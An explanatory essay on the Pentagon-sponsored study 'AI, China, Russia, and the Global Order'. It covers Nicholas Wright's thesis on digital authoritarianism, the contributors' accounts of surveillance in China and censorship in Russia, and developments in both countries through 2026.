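# AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order: the Pentagon-sponsored study of digital authoritarianism

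## How the study came about in 2018 and what it argued

*AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* is a collection of essays about how artificial intelligence may change governments and the rivalry between them. An office of the US Joint Staff released it as a white paper in December 2018, and the US Air Force's Air University Press reissued it as a book in October 2019. Its editor, Nicholas Wright of Georgetown University, argued that AI may let large industrial states make their citizens rich while keeping tight control over them. He called this digital authoritarianism, meaning authoritarian rule that depends on digital technology for surveillance, censorship and the prediction of behaviour. For decades most political observers had believed that only liberal democracy could make a big country that rich. If another route exists, or merely seems to, governments have a reason to try it, and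 the worldwide contest between types of government that seemed to end with the Cold War could start again.

### From a magazine essay to a Pentagon book

The study came from an office called Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA). NSI, the contractor that publishes SMA's work, writes in *Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA) Program* that the programme began in 2000 and provides planning support to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations around the world. SMA consults academics and other specialists on problems that fall outside the expertise of any one service or agency. According to Astorino-Courtois, in *Strategic Multi-layer Assessment Report Card*, a section of the Joint Staff known as J-39 accepts and coordinates the projects, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office carries them out. The EastWest Institute, which employed one of the contributors,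 noted in *Dr. Saalman Contributes to White Paper on AI in China* (2019) that the Department of Defense sponsored this study.

Wright published the core of the argument before the white paper, in his *Foreign Affairs* essay "How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order" of 10 July 2018. He set out the mechanism of control, used China to test whether a state could build it, and ended with advice to democracies. SMA hosted him that autumn for a talk based on the essay, which NSI's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018) summarises, and he then drew on the essay again for his chapters in the white paper. The wording became slightly more cautious, from a new model that "will spark renewed international competition" in the essay to one that "may help fuel and shape" that competition in the white paper.

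The title pages list 24 contributors in alphabetical order, so the white paper is cited as Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues (2018), *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order*, and the book as Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues (2019), *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order*. Wright edited both, with Mariah Yager of SMA as integration editor. Both carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not US government policy. The two texts differ slightly. For example, the book's references for chapter 15, by the political scientist Kacie Miura, include an article published on 7 March 2019, three months after the date on the white paper.

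The book has 27 chapters in six parts. Wright wrote all four chapters of Part I, which move from the technology to its effect on governments and then to competition and crises between states. Part II (chapters 5 to 8) covers control inside China and Russia, and Part III (9 to 13) covers the spread of their methods abroad. Part IV (14 to 17) is about whether tighter control at home would change Chinese foreign policy. Part V (18 to 22) covers military uses, and Part VI (23 to 27) consists of short stories, a visual piece and essays. The overall argument is therefore Wright's, and the specialists who follow him test parts of it, some with open scepticism.

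### Which AI problem the study is about

Chapter 2 sorts AI's consequences for the world into three "bundles", because people who argue about how much AI matters often have different consequences in mind. One bundle is the effect on domestic political regimes. Wright used "regime" to include state institutions and how they interact with the rest of society, as well as the government of the day. Another is economic and military upheaval, which he called the "nth industrial revolution" because people have been announcing a fourth industrial revolution since the 1940s. The last is the "singularity", the point at which AI exceeds human intelligence and escapes human control.

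He focused the study on the regime question because it had received the least attention. He thought the economic upheaval was real but familiar. A driver who loses a job to a self-driving car is in much the same position as a shop worker who lost one to Amazon, and governments have welfare and retraining for such cases, even if the politics are hard.

He put superintelligence aside, although he wrote that it might arrive this century and could destroy humanity. Nobody knew when, whether or how it would come, which limited what anyone could usefully plan. He compared it with nuclear weapons, which the world has survived through careful management and luck, and he doubted that anyone could persuade Russian, Chinese or American leaders to stop AI programmes they saw as vital to their security. He also thought other problems would arrive sooner. That last reason holds only while the singularity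 is far off. If it is close, the bundles are no longer separate, because it then matters a great deal what type of government controls the most capable systems.

### Why the new technology suited surveillance

Chapter 1 begins the study's argument about digital authoritarianism by dating the present era of AI to about 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs and roughly halved the error rate on a difficult object-recognition test. Wright attributed the progress to faster computers, the availability of large labelled datasets and the accumulation of several moderate improvements to algorithms, rather than to any single discovery.

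Progress after that was uneven. AI became much better at perception, which covers recognising faces and speech and finding patterns in data that people would miss. It also became good at choosing actions in closed settings such as the board game Go, where a program could learn from 100 million games or more, but not at open-ended judgement. These advances suited governments that wanted to watch their populations, because cheap cameras and telephones could now recognise a face or a voice, and software could search the results.

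Wright named two limits of AI systems at the time. They needed enormous amounts of training data, which people usually had to label first (for example, by marking whether a picture showed a cat), and they had a poor grasp of context. His example of the second was a picture of a baby holding something that might be a toothbrush or a gun, which a person could identify by common sense but the software could not. He concluded that any surveillance state would need large numbers of human workers "for the foreseeable future", and that for about five years most of the effort would go into pilot projects and building datasets.

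Language models have since removed much of the labelling problem, at least for text. They learn by predicting the next word across huge quantities of unlabelled writing, and can then sort messages by topic or tone from a written instruction and perhaps a few examples. A censor who wanted software to catch a new euphemism in 2018 needed staff to label many posts that used it, but can now describe the euphemism in a sentence. Models that also process images and sound extend this to pictures and recordings. Models have also become better at handling context, though this problem is less fully solved. They usually interpret irony, allusion and earlier parts of a conversation correctly, but still make confident mistakes. Wright had identified both limits as the busiest areas of research, so this progress is consistent with his account. He also allowed for a falling need for labour, writing in chapter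 3 that a state could build a censorship system around a large human staff and gradually cut or redeploy that staff later.

Part of the data problem remains. A language model can interpret a message, but no amount of text shows which residents of a city will organise a protest next year. A system needs records of what people later did to predict that.

### How prediction is supposed to make control cheap

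Wright called records like these ground truth data. They include tax returns, medical files, police and court records, and bank statements. They are reliable and concern known individuals, and governments either hold them or decide who may. He contrasted them with the broad, loose data that telephones, payments and cameras produce about people. Loose data is of little use alone, but combining it with ground truth data creates a training set in which the reliable records act as labels. A program can then learn which patterns of telephone use tend to go with tax evasion or a criminal record. He cited the Chinese lender Smart Finance, which reportedly used details such as typing speed and battery charge to predict whether borrowers would repay.

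This is also how Wright answered the common claim that China has more data than the West. Facebook and Google were not behind in users worldwide. China's advantage came from combining data across platforms and adding government records, and Wright advised that democracies "should not compete" in this area. Detailed records on a few million closely watched people can also train a system that is then used on everyone else. He gave Xinjiang, the heavily policed region in western China, as the obvious example.

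The Soviet Union's apparatus of control was expensive, and stopping the movement of information damaged its economy. Wright thought AI could reduce both the expense and the damage. Software that recognises topics can block political discussion while leaving business, science and shopping alone. Software that predicts dissent can direct police attention to a few people, so the state need not put pressure on everyone.

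Fear of surveillance also makes people censor themselves. Wright wrote that self-censorship was perhaps the most important tool of the Stasi, the East German secret police. People who believe that a system can detect even their intentions will be careful about much more than what they say aloud. He also drew on the psychological claim that behaviour shapes belief, giving the example of compulsory seatbelts, which eventually changed what people thought of seatbelts. Citizens who act like responsible members of society so that the system will make favourable predictions about them may come to believe in the role. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because wearing a seatbelt clearly benefits the wearer, and not everyone who performed loyalty for decades under the Soviet system came to feel it.

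The last element is economic planning. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, had argued that with enough information central authorities could predict and steer market forces. Wright saw this as a possible remedy for the planning failure that held back the Soviet economy, and suggested that AI could shift the balance between planning and markets without replacing markets. He offered little support beyond Ma's opinion. Soviet planners lacked computing power, but they also relied on factory managers who had strong incentives to misreport, and better prediction alone would not remove those incentives.

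### A worked example

Wright gave no error rates for a system that predicts dissent, so the figures in this example are invented. In a city of 10 million people, 1,000 will try to organise protests in the coming year. A system catches 99% of those organisers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

The test flags 990 of the 1,000 organisers and 1% of the other 9,999,000 residents, which is 99,990 people. Of the roughly 101,000 people flagged, fewer than one in a hundred is an organiser. When almost nobody belongs to the group a test is meant to find, even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more wrong results than correct ones.

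A security service that does not mind false accusations could do a lot with this list, though a court that cares about innocence could not use it. The system cuts the number of people the police have to watch from 10 million to 101,000, about 1% of the city, and that group includes nearly every future organiser. Without arresting anyone yet, the state can read their messages, refuse them train tickets or send an officer to talk to them, and then use what it learns to shorten the list. A second test of the same quality would leave about 980 organisers and 1,000 others if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. That assumption is generous, because two programs trained on similar records tend to be wrong about the same people.

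The errors may even help the state if they are limited. Everyone in the city will know some harmless person who received a visit, and will conclude that it could happen to them. But people still have a reason to obey, because an organiser has a 99% risk of being on the list and an obedient citizen has a 1% risk. If the state flagged people more or less at random, that gap would close and they would have little reason to obey.

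How well the idea would work depends on the error rates. If the system catches 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, the list grows to about 501,000 people, with one organiser for every 557 names. Real systems might well do worse, because there are few past organisers to learn from, police records show who was caught rather than who organised, and people who know about the system change their habits. Prediction can therefore make control cheaper without being accurate about individuals, but only if the state has enough staff to work through the list. Wright's evidence does not show that it makes control cheap. By his figures, China spent at least $196 billion on internal security in 2017, 12% more than the year before. He thought new data platforms probably accounted for much of the rise, so any savings were still to come.

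Wright replied to such doubts that the model did not have to work in the long run. It had to be plausible enough for some governments to pursue, because a government with a believable alternative feels no pressure to liberalise, and communism and fascism lost their appeal only after large countries had tried them thoroughly. Even if a regime's economy stalled, it would still have powerful means of suppressing the resulting discontent. This is a fair point about how ideologies behave, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, since even a failed system counts as evidence for it as long as somebody tried to build one.

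### Three waves, and some optimism

In Chapter 3, Wright places this in a longer history. He divided present-day regimes into liberal democracies, which combine competitive elections with legal limits on government; authoritarian regimes, which govern from above whether or not the public consents; and hybrid regimes, which mix the two and often last a long time without turning into either. He saw a digital variant of each emerging, with the United States, China and Russia respectively as his examples. He thought the authoritarian variant differed most from its predecessors because surveillance and censorship depend on perception.

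Wright took his historical framework from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who in 1991 described democracy as spreading in waves, each followed by a retreat. Wright extended this account to the present.

| Period | Number of democracies | New form of authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, 1820s–1926 | Rises to about 29 | |
| First reverse wave, 1922–1942 | Falls to 12 | Fascism |
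| Second wave, 1945–1960s | Peaks at 36 in 1962 | |
| Second reverse wave, 1960–1975 | Falls to 30 | Bureaucratic authoritarianism, a lasting form of military rule in Latin America |
| Third wave, 1974–2006 | At least 30 countries become democracies by 1990 | |
| Third reverse wave, from about 2006 | Declining, according to Freedom House | Digital authoritarianism |

Huntington had suggested that a third retreat might involve an "electronic dictatorship". The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on two earlier cases. Wright also dates the start of the retreat to around 2006 and the leap in AI to around 2012, so AI may prolong the retreat but cannot have started it. He acknowledged in a note that other scholars, including Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, believed democracy had held steady.

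Wright was guardedly optimistic about the democracies themselves. He thought countries with strong traditions of individual liberty would probably use the technology differently from countries without them. One example was Total Information Awareness, a system the Pentagon's research agency began building in the early 2000s to pool Americans' medical, financial and other data. Congress cut its funding after protests from the press and civil liberties groups, but Wright mentioned that it also left some workarounds in place that the public did not know about, which somewhat weakens the example. American governments had also broken up or restrained powerful companies before, from the trusts of Theodore Roosevelt's time to AT&T and Microsoft, and regulators had eventually caught up with radio and television. Wright expected laws and public resistance to keep governments from freely merging tax,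 medical and police records with all the data phones collect, which would limit what their AI could learn.

Wright also saw little appetite in established democracies for a different system. Fewer people in the West told pollsters that democracy was "essential", but he contrasted this with Brazil, where the share wanting a strong leader who would break the rules rose from 48% in November 2016 to 89% in March 2018. He thought a visible rival might even help democracies, because most people find data policy dull and a working dystopia abroad would give them a reason to care about it. It would also oblige governments and technology companies at home to explain how they were different. But he allowed that a democracy under constant attack from AI-made disinformation might hand its defence to a few powerful agencies or companies and become a version of the garrison state that President Eisenhower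 had warned against.

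## What the authors reported about control in China and Russia

Wright's argument depends on governments being able to combine their records and act on the results. Four of the specialists in the book by Ahmed and colleagues examined what the Chinese and Russian governments had built by 2018. They reported that the governments were ambitious but had made fairly little use of AI.

### Social management in China

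Samantha Hoffman, a visiting fellow at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, traced Chinese surveillance to what the Chinese Communist Party calls social management, an idea that dates from the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. The leadership uses social management to manage the Party itself and the Party's relations with everyone else, in order to keep the Party in power. The idea rests on the Leninist belief that a small, scientifically guided vanguard can lead the people. In Mao's version, the "mass line", officials gather the public's scattered opinions, turn them into systematic policy and explain that policy until people adopt it as their own.

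The engineering approach came largely from Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's rocket programme, who in 1957 urged Chinese social scientists to apply systems thinking to social problems. The Party's theorists returned to his ideas when they rebuilt the system of government after Mao. In 1984 an official report argued that a few individuals could no longer manage society effectively, and that leaders needed data, systems analysis and decision models to have any foresight.

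Hoffman treated three later projects as steps towards automating this process. Grid management, which Shanghai and other cities introduced in 2001 and 2002, divides a city into small areas whose managers collect information and try to settle problems early. Police photographs of protests go into the same system. Hoffman described the Golden Shield Project as an administrative network that linked the Ministry of Public Security to its local bureaus and let agencies share information automatically. It is different from the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Once people had to give their real names to book travel or buy a phone contract, a hotel check-in could show up in a police database. Social credit, the third project, adds consequences for the individual. People take part because the technology also makes life easier, as electronic payment does, and because staying out can hurt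 them and the people close to them.

On this account, the Party's idea of automating social management came before the leap in AI technology. Wright dated that leap to 2012, more than thirty years after Party theorists began to discuss the idea. Hoffman thought the timing of social credit had more to do with improved technical capacity than with a change in policy.

She also saw a danger inside the Party, because officials who can watch the public can also watch their rivals. Better surveillance may therefore make leaders more afraid of one another while protecting the regime from its citizens. She suspected that Zhou Yongkang, who oversaw the expansion of grid management between 2002 and 2012, had abused his position to watch rivals. Xi Jinping has since taken charge of the central bodies for state security and cybersecurity.

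### Credit cities and competing departments

Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Berkeley, who did field research in China, described social credit as a collection of blacklists, rewards and data-sharing arrangements that officials hoped would get people to obey existing laws. She wrote that many foreign news reports were mistaken in describing a system in which cameras watch everyone and a central computer adjusts a single score for each citizen. US Vice President Mike Pence gave a similar picture in 2018, when he called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

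Ahmed studied "credit cities", where a local government and a technology company pool data to judge how trustworthy people and businesses are. Suzhou, a city of 10.6 million near Shanghai, worked with the payments company Ant Financial on a scheme called Osmanthus Points. Residents started at 100 points and could reach 200. Giving blood, volunteering or winning an award raised the score, and appearing on a government blacklist lowered it. As far as Ahmed could tell, the only penalty for a low score was missing the rewards, some of which the city had not yet introduced. Fuzhou's version, Jasmine Points, offered umbrella rental without a deposit and discounts at an unstaffed supermarket. JD Finance, which built it, advertised its use of AI but did not make clear whether AI judged residents or only recognised their faces. Most people seemed to ignore both schemes.

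Officials were more worried about their data. They complained of "information islands", departments that did not share records with one another and had too little access to technology companies' data. A new cybersecurity law could make this worse, because departments might be punished if files they shared leaked. In one Chinese survey of the public, only 29.2% of respondents approved of sharing credit information in general. When organisers of a credit cities summit surveyed mayors in 2017, 81% expected the social credit system to take about ten more years to be fully in place.

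Jeffrey Ding of Oxford found similar trouble in AI policy. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and called AI "irreplaceable" for keeping society stable. Ding advised against treating such plans as achievements. The science and industry ministries were fighting over who would guide AI development, and data was again kept in separate pools because of divided interests. A semiconductor fund that the government set up in 2014 had announced $150 billion but invested $12 billion, while Samsung alone spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in a single year. Even when projects are funded, he wrote, past science megaprojects have often favoured politically connected institutions over good laboratories.

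Wright thought China's advantage lay in combining loose data with reliable government records. The chapters by Ahmed and Ding weaken this important part of his thesis, because they describe departments that had mostly not combined the two. But Ding also reported that leading facial-recognition companies were working closely with the police in Xinjiang. The state could concentrate its resources on a population it feared without having a system that worked nationwide.

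### What became of social credit

In March 2025 the Party and the State Council issued a guideline on the social credit system with 23 measures, which called for unified rules covering all types of entities, according to the government website gov.cn. Experts cited by gov.cn in April hoped it would deal with fragmented rules and "data silos". Ahmed had recorded much the same complaint seven years earlier. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) pointed out that there was still no universal score for every person and company, and the main concern was whether businesses could trust one another.

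China's government published a draft national law on social credit for comment in November 2022, according to the law firm CMS. The legislature had not enacted it by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

A business that Chinese officials classify as seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings, as Interesse explains in *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. Under rules in force since April 2026, a company can apply to have negative records removed from public databases, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*. The State Council later introduced a framework for evaluating companies' credit, partly to help small firms borrow, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026).

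All this is much closer to Ahmed's account than to Pence's. As late as November 2026, a Chinese legal scholar was still warning that adding AI to social credit could lead to mass surveillance, according to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026).

China has more recently issued rules for a national "distributed digital identity" system, which may matter more for Wright's argument. In *China* (2026), the rights group Chinese Human Rights Defenders expects the system to erode what is left of online anonymity. Departments can match their records far more easily when they use the same verified identity for each person. If the system works as its critics fear, it could remove some of the technical obstacles that Ahmed described, though it would not make rival departments want to cooperate.

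### Facial recognition as a test of the thesis

The police buy their own technology, so the slow progress of social credit is a poor guide to policing. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used those purchases to study whether AI helps the Chinese state contain unrest, and whether the state's demand for control helps AI companies innovate. They combined records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with data on almost 3 million government contracts and the software releases of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

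Local officials responded to unrest by buying AI. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is some evidence for Wright's claim that AI makes control cheaper, although hiring fewer officers does not necessarily reduce total spending.

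It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the software look like a cause of unrest. The economists therefore used the weather, which police can't control and which makes protests more likely on some days than others, especially when people are also protesting elsewhere in the country. They tested whether weather that usually favours unrest produced less of it in places that already had more facial recognition.

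A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras at least halved it. AI systems bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which counts against the explanation that places with more AI had better local governments. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the basic version of the analysis, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

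The companies also gained. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered as a result.

So control and innovation reinforced each other, at least for facial recognition in those years. But the economists described the new products as mostly small advances, and they did not think that China's stability rested mainly on AI or that its AI industry rested mainly on repression. They also did not test whether AI could predict from merged records who will organise a protest next year, which is harder than recognising a face in a crowd. A local police force can use cameras and software without waiting for other departments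 to share their files, which may be why facial recognition spread while credit cities struggled.

Language models have since entered this kind of work. In September 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that had misused its Claude models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). The operators evidently found the models useful enough to risk detection by a foreign company. The case involved intelligence gathering, so it is not evidence of how much ordinary police and censors use such models. Also in September, Hong Kong announced plans for an AI-powered "City Brain", which the rights group also sees as a surveillance risk. Ahmed noted that Alibaba's earlier City Brain mostly managed traffic, so the name alone is weak evidence of surveillance.

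### Russia's looser system

Jaclyn Kerr of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a very different approach in Russia. Until about 2012 the government left the Russian internet largely uncensored, even while it tightened restrictions on the mainstream media. Mass protests in 2011 and 2012, organised partly through social media, changed its mind. But Russia was a hybrid regime that still drew some of its legitimacy from elections and constitutional rights, and open, blanket censorship would have damaged that legitimacy. Kerr thought the government therefore favoured methods it could deny or pass off as ordinary law enforcement.

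Vague laws were one method of control in Russia. From 2012 the government kept a blacklist of websites. A 2014 law allowed it to block sites for incitement to extremism or riots before any trial, and it used the law to block leading opposition news outlets during the annexation of Crimea. Another law made bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers register and follow media regulations. Officials almost never enforced these laws systematically. They punished a few people as examples, and others became more careful because they could not tell who would be next.

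Russia's security services have access to telephone and internet traffic through a system called SORM. It grew out of a 1995 law and expanded to cover internet traffic in 1998 and social media platforms from 2014. Amendments passed in 2016 required companies to store the content of communications for six months and telecoms firms to keep records of who contacted whom for three years. Kerr said it was not always clear what the security services did with the data.

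The government also pressured owners. Pavel Durov, who founded VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, lost his job as chief executive and left the country in 2014. He said this was because he had refused to hand over users' data or block opposition pages. Men close to the Kremlin came to own a majority of the company.

The authorities and their helpers often tried to drown out criticism rather than remove all of it. Paid commentators and automated accounts spread favourable stories or distracted people from political discussion. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, they circulated several competing explanations, which left people unsure what to believe.

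Durov next founded Telegram, an encrypted messaging app, and refused to give the security services its encryption keys. In April 2018 the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered internet providers to block the app. Telegram kept working, but the providers temporarily cut off many unrelated sites, and people protested.

The failure raises the question of whether Russia censored lightly by choice or because it could not do any better. Kerr thought both played a part, and she left open whether Russia would eventually converge with China. She recognised that AI might make thorough censorship easier, but she expected Russia to use it mainly for more convincing and more precisely targeted propaganda if its existing approach kept working.

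### Blocked apps, Max and the whitelist

By 2026 Russia had given up much of its earlier restraint. It was blocking both WhatsApp and Telegram, and people were getting around the blocks with second phones and VPNs, services that route traffic past them, according to Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026). The blocks still worked far better than the attempt in 2018. In June, Antipov's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026) reported that WhatsApp had lost 43% of its Russian audience and Telegram 49%.

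The state also backed a replacement, a domestic messaging app called Max. It became Russia's largest by monthly reach in July 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Max стал крупнейшим мессенджером по месячному охвату в России* (2026). Later that month its developer, VK, announced that the main mobile carriers would stop charging for the data Max uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). VK is also the company behind the network that Durov had to leave, so the state has benefited from its earlier pressure on owners. The European Union imposed sanctions on VK and on Max's own company in July, describing the app as full of tools for spying on its users, according to CNews' *Мессенджер «Макс» попал под санкции «за шпионаж». VK тоже зацепило* (2026).

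The Russian government's crudest measure is to switch off mobile internet. During the widespread shutdowns of 2025, it introduced a "whitelist" of sites that keep working, including government services, banks, online marketplaces and Russian social media. Antoniuk reported in *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (2026) that the government had announced such restrictions for central Moscow during two summits in October 2026.

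Pedler's *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (2026) reports that Amnezia, a VPN provider, counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. Amnezia has a commercial interest in the subject, and some of the outages may not have been deliberate. Mobile and home connections failed in Moscow and St Petersburg on 23 November for unknown reasons, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026).

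On Kerr's question, Russia has moved a long way towards China's aims, but with much blunter tools. Both states want their citizens on domestic platforms that the security services can read, and Russia now openly blocks the alternatives. The war in Ukraine probably explains much of the change, because after the full-scale invasion of 2022 the government had less of a democratic reputation to protect and could justify more control in the name of security.

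Chinese censors mostly remove particular sites and posts and leave everything else running. During a Russian shutdown, voice calls and Wi-Fi still work, but people using mobile internet can reach only the sites that officials have approved. Wright expected AI to let a state suppress political activity without disturbing business. Russian officials are trying to do this by hand with their list of approved sites, but on mobile internet they block every business that isn't on the list as well as the opposition.

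The list is also hard to maintain. Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) quotes the digital development minister as saying that by November 2026 the list contained more than 900 services and had almost reached the limit of what mobile operators could technically handle. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that some approved sites carried banned material, including advertisements for VPNs.

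Users have also adapted. Russian interest in previously little-known messaging apps rose by a quarter in three months, according to CNews' *Все не заблокируют. Россияне стремительно перебираются в экзотические мессенджеры* (2026). In October, WhatsApp's audience on Android phones grew for the first time since the blocks began, and Telegram's was growing too, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026).

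## The futures the authors described

Much of the rest of the book by Ahmed and colleagues is about what could follow if systems like these improved and states came to depend on them. The contributors made conditional arguments about what China might do if AI gave its leaders more control at home, and in Part VI some of them wrote fiction. They did not agree on a set of scenarios or assign probabilities to them. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy who wrote one of the two prefaces, warned that present trends are a poor guide to the future because it depends on choices between options people barely understand yet.

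### Two views of the balance of power

Chris Demchak of the US Naval War College thought that four things would decide a conflict in which both sides used AI, and that China led in three of them. The first was scale. A large population supplies more engineers, customers and data, and China was also collecting data abroad by legal and illegal means. The second was foreknowledge, or knowing what an adversary can do and is likely to do next. She pointed to the theft of files from the US government's personnel agency and to the Chinese presence in other countries' infrastructure, which could help China find officials and executives to bribe, bully or blackmail. The third was strategic coherence, the ability to set a long-term goal and make ministries and companies work towards it. Democracies were ahead only in the speed of innovation and analysis, thanks to their technology companies and some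 of their armed forces.

She saw the established democracies as a shrinking minority of about 900 million people, with the other 90% of the world living under more authoritarian governments. She cited estimates that insecure computer networks were costing these democracies 1–2% of their economic output a year. She wanted them to give up hope of containing China and pool their money and talent in a cyber defence alliance.

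James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought this sort of alarm was overdone, and gave five reasons why China's model would have limited reach:

- Few people abroad admired the Chinese system. China got its way mainly through money and pressure, which made enemies.
- The Communist Party's legitimacy was fading as its leaders grew more distant from the revolution. Chinese visitors to Taiwan could see that its former ruling party had given up one-party rule without the chaos that Beijing predicted.
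- Innovation would slow relative to the United States as Xi Jinping put more of the economy under state direction.
- China might not use AI in war any better than the United States, since new weapons give little advantage without good doctrine.
- Pervasive surveillance would appeal to some governments but not to their citizens, and China could not export the institutions that made it work at home.

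Much of the disagreement is about central direction. Demchak thought Xi's power to give orders across the economy was a strength, while Lewis thought it was a handicap. He argued that Chinese technology had advanced faster when markets directed investment, and that China still bought its most advanced chips abroad after spending heavily on its own. The feuding ministries and underspent chip fund in Jeffrey Ding's chapter support Lewis, and suggest that Demchak's "strategic coherence" was more of an aim than an achievement. Her argument about foreknowledge is also weak, because she accepted that neither side had as much of it as it wanted.

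But Lewis was less confident than he first appears. He expected the United States to stay ahead only if it had "strategic competence", which he left out of his list of areas where it was superior to China. Demchak had a similar complaint, that democracies could not agree on a strategy.

They also disagreed about data. Lewis flatly denied that China had an advantage. He argued that Chinese companies such as Alibaba had mostly Chinese users because foreigners distrusted them, while Facebook and Google served the whole world and had, by his estimate, twice as much data. Wright thought China's advantage came from linking records rather than from having more users. Demchak was thinking partly of data that China bought or stole abroad.

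All three could be right, because different tasks need different data. Facebook's worldwide records would do little to predict which residents of a Chinese city will protest, and Chinese tax and police files would not help sell advertising in Brazil. Lewis wrote that different kinds of AI need different data, and conceded that weaker privacy rules could give China an advantage in some of them. Wright's version matters most for control at home, though in 2018 the advantage was still mostly potential.

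### What a more secure Party might do abroad

Benjamin Chang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expected AI to make authoritarian rule much easier to scale up, because software could do most of the work of the more than 2 million people who then censored China's internet. He thought this would damage relations with the United States in two ways. The more life in China resembled dystopian fiction, the more Americans would see the rivalry as a struggle between ideologies. He cited research on European history that found ideological distance tends to predict conflict. And if tighter control drove out foreign businesses and academics and made spying more difficult, American officials would know less about Chinese intentions in a crisis.

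Chang also thought China might become more assertive. China had spent more on domestic security than on external defence every year since 2010, and 18.6% more in 2017. Leaders who believed they had solved the problem of unrest could turn some of their attention outward. If machines did the work of police, leaders would also need fewer supporters to stay in power and would have less reason to fear punishment at home for losing a war.

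Kacie Miura, also of MIT, agreed that AI could free Chinese leaders from domestic pressure, but she pointed out that this pressure had both encouraged and discouraged compromise with other countries. In the early 1990s, after the Tiananmen crackdown and during unrest in Xinjiang, China compromised over its borders with Central Asian neighbours in return for promises not to help separatists. A Party that felt safe would have had less reason to make that deal. But the Party had also encouraged popular nationalism to strengthen its legitimacy, which made it politically risky to back down in disputes, and rival factions took hard lines to avoid looking weak. Leaders who could manage public opinion and watch their rivals would find compromise easier.

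Miura therefore expected leaders to be freer to choose confrontation or cooperation. She also thought that better control of the bureaucracy would let China send clearer signals in a crisis, whereas Chang expected the country to become more opaque. Both can happen, since a government may send consistent messages while outsiders know less about what is behind them. Miura's main worry was that frightened advisers would stop criticising bad policies, so that a well-coordinated government would make avoidable mistakes.

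Rachel Esplin Odell, another MIT researcher, doubted that the Party would ever feel safe. Its legitimacy rested on economic growth, and continued growth required reforms that would hurt powerful interests. She thought the surveillance reflected this insecurity and that Western governments misread it as strength. They then assumed that a government so repressive at home must also want to overturn the international order. She argued that China's trade deals, infrastructure projects abroad and even naval expansion mostly served its need for growth and largely supported the status quo. Treating them as a plan for domination would strengthen Chinese hardliners, so she recommended trade agreements that included China and joint rules to prevent incidents at sea.

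Odell thought AI could keep the public quiet but would do much less about rivals within the Party, whom its leaders feared most. Miura thought it could help with both. Samantha Hoffman suspected that a security chief had used his position to spy on rivals. This suggests a complication for Miura's view, because whoever runs the surveillance may be one of the people the leader needs to watch.

Odell's argument is weaker on behaviour than on motives. An insecure government can still act aggressively, and a larger military presence in disputed waters changes the status quo for the neighbours whatever its motive. Major General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff, who wrote the other preface, concluded only that tighter control at home would not necessarily make China more expansionist, and the chapters support little more than that. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University added that AI had so far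 played little part in Chinese foreign-policy decisions, so its influence on foreign relations depended largely on what governments believed about it.

### Switching off Chongqing

Wright saw another reason why surveillance might fail to make the Party feel safe. In chapter 4 he asked what would happen if someone switched off the systems that governed a major city such as Chongqing during a crisis around 2028. He did not specify the crisis, but an example could be Chinese and American forces coming close to fighting over Taiwan.

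American planners who wanted to put pressure on Beijing without killing anyone might consider disabling the cameras, identity checks and police databases of one inland city. This might look mild to them, since they could restore everything the next day. But Chinese leaders could reasonably take the attack as an attempt to overthrow them, and respond to that rather than to the loss of some cameras. Police in a huge city would be unable to find people or follow what they were saying, at a moment when fear of war might bring crowds onto the streets, and the same could happen in Beijing next. Wright noted that many observers consider the survival of the regime to be the leadership's main concern.

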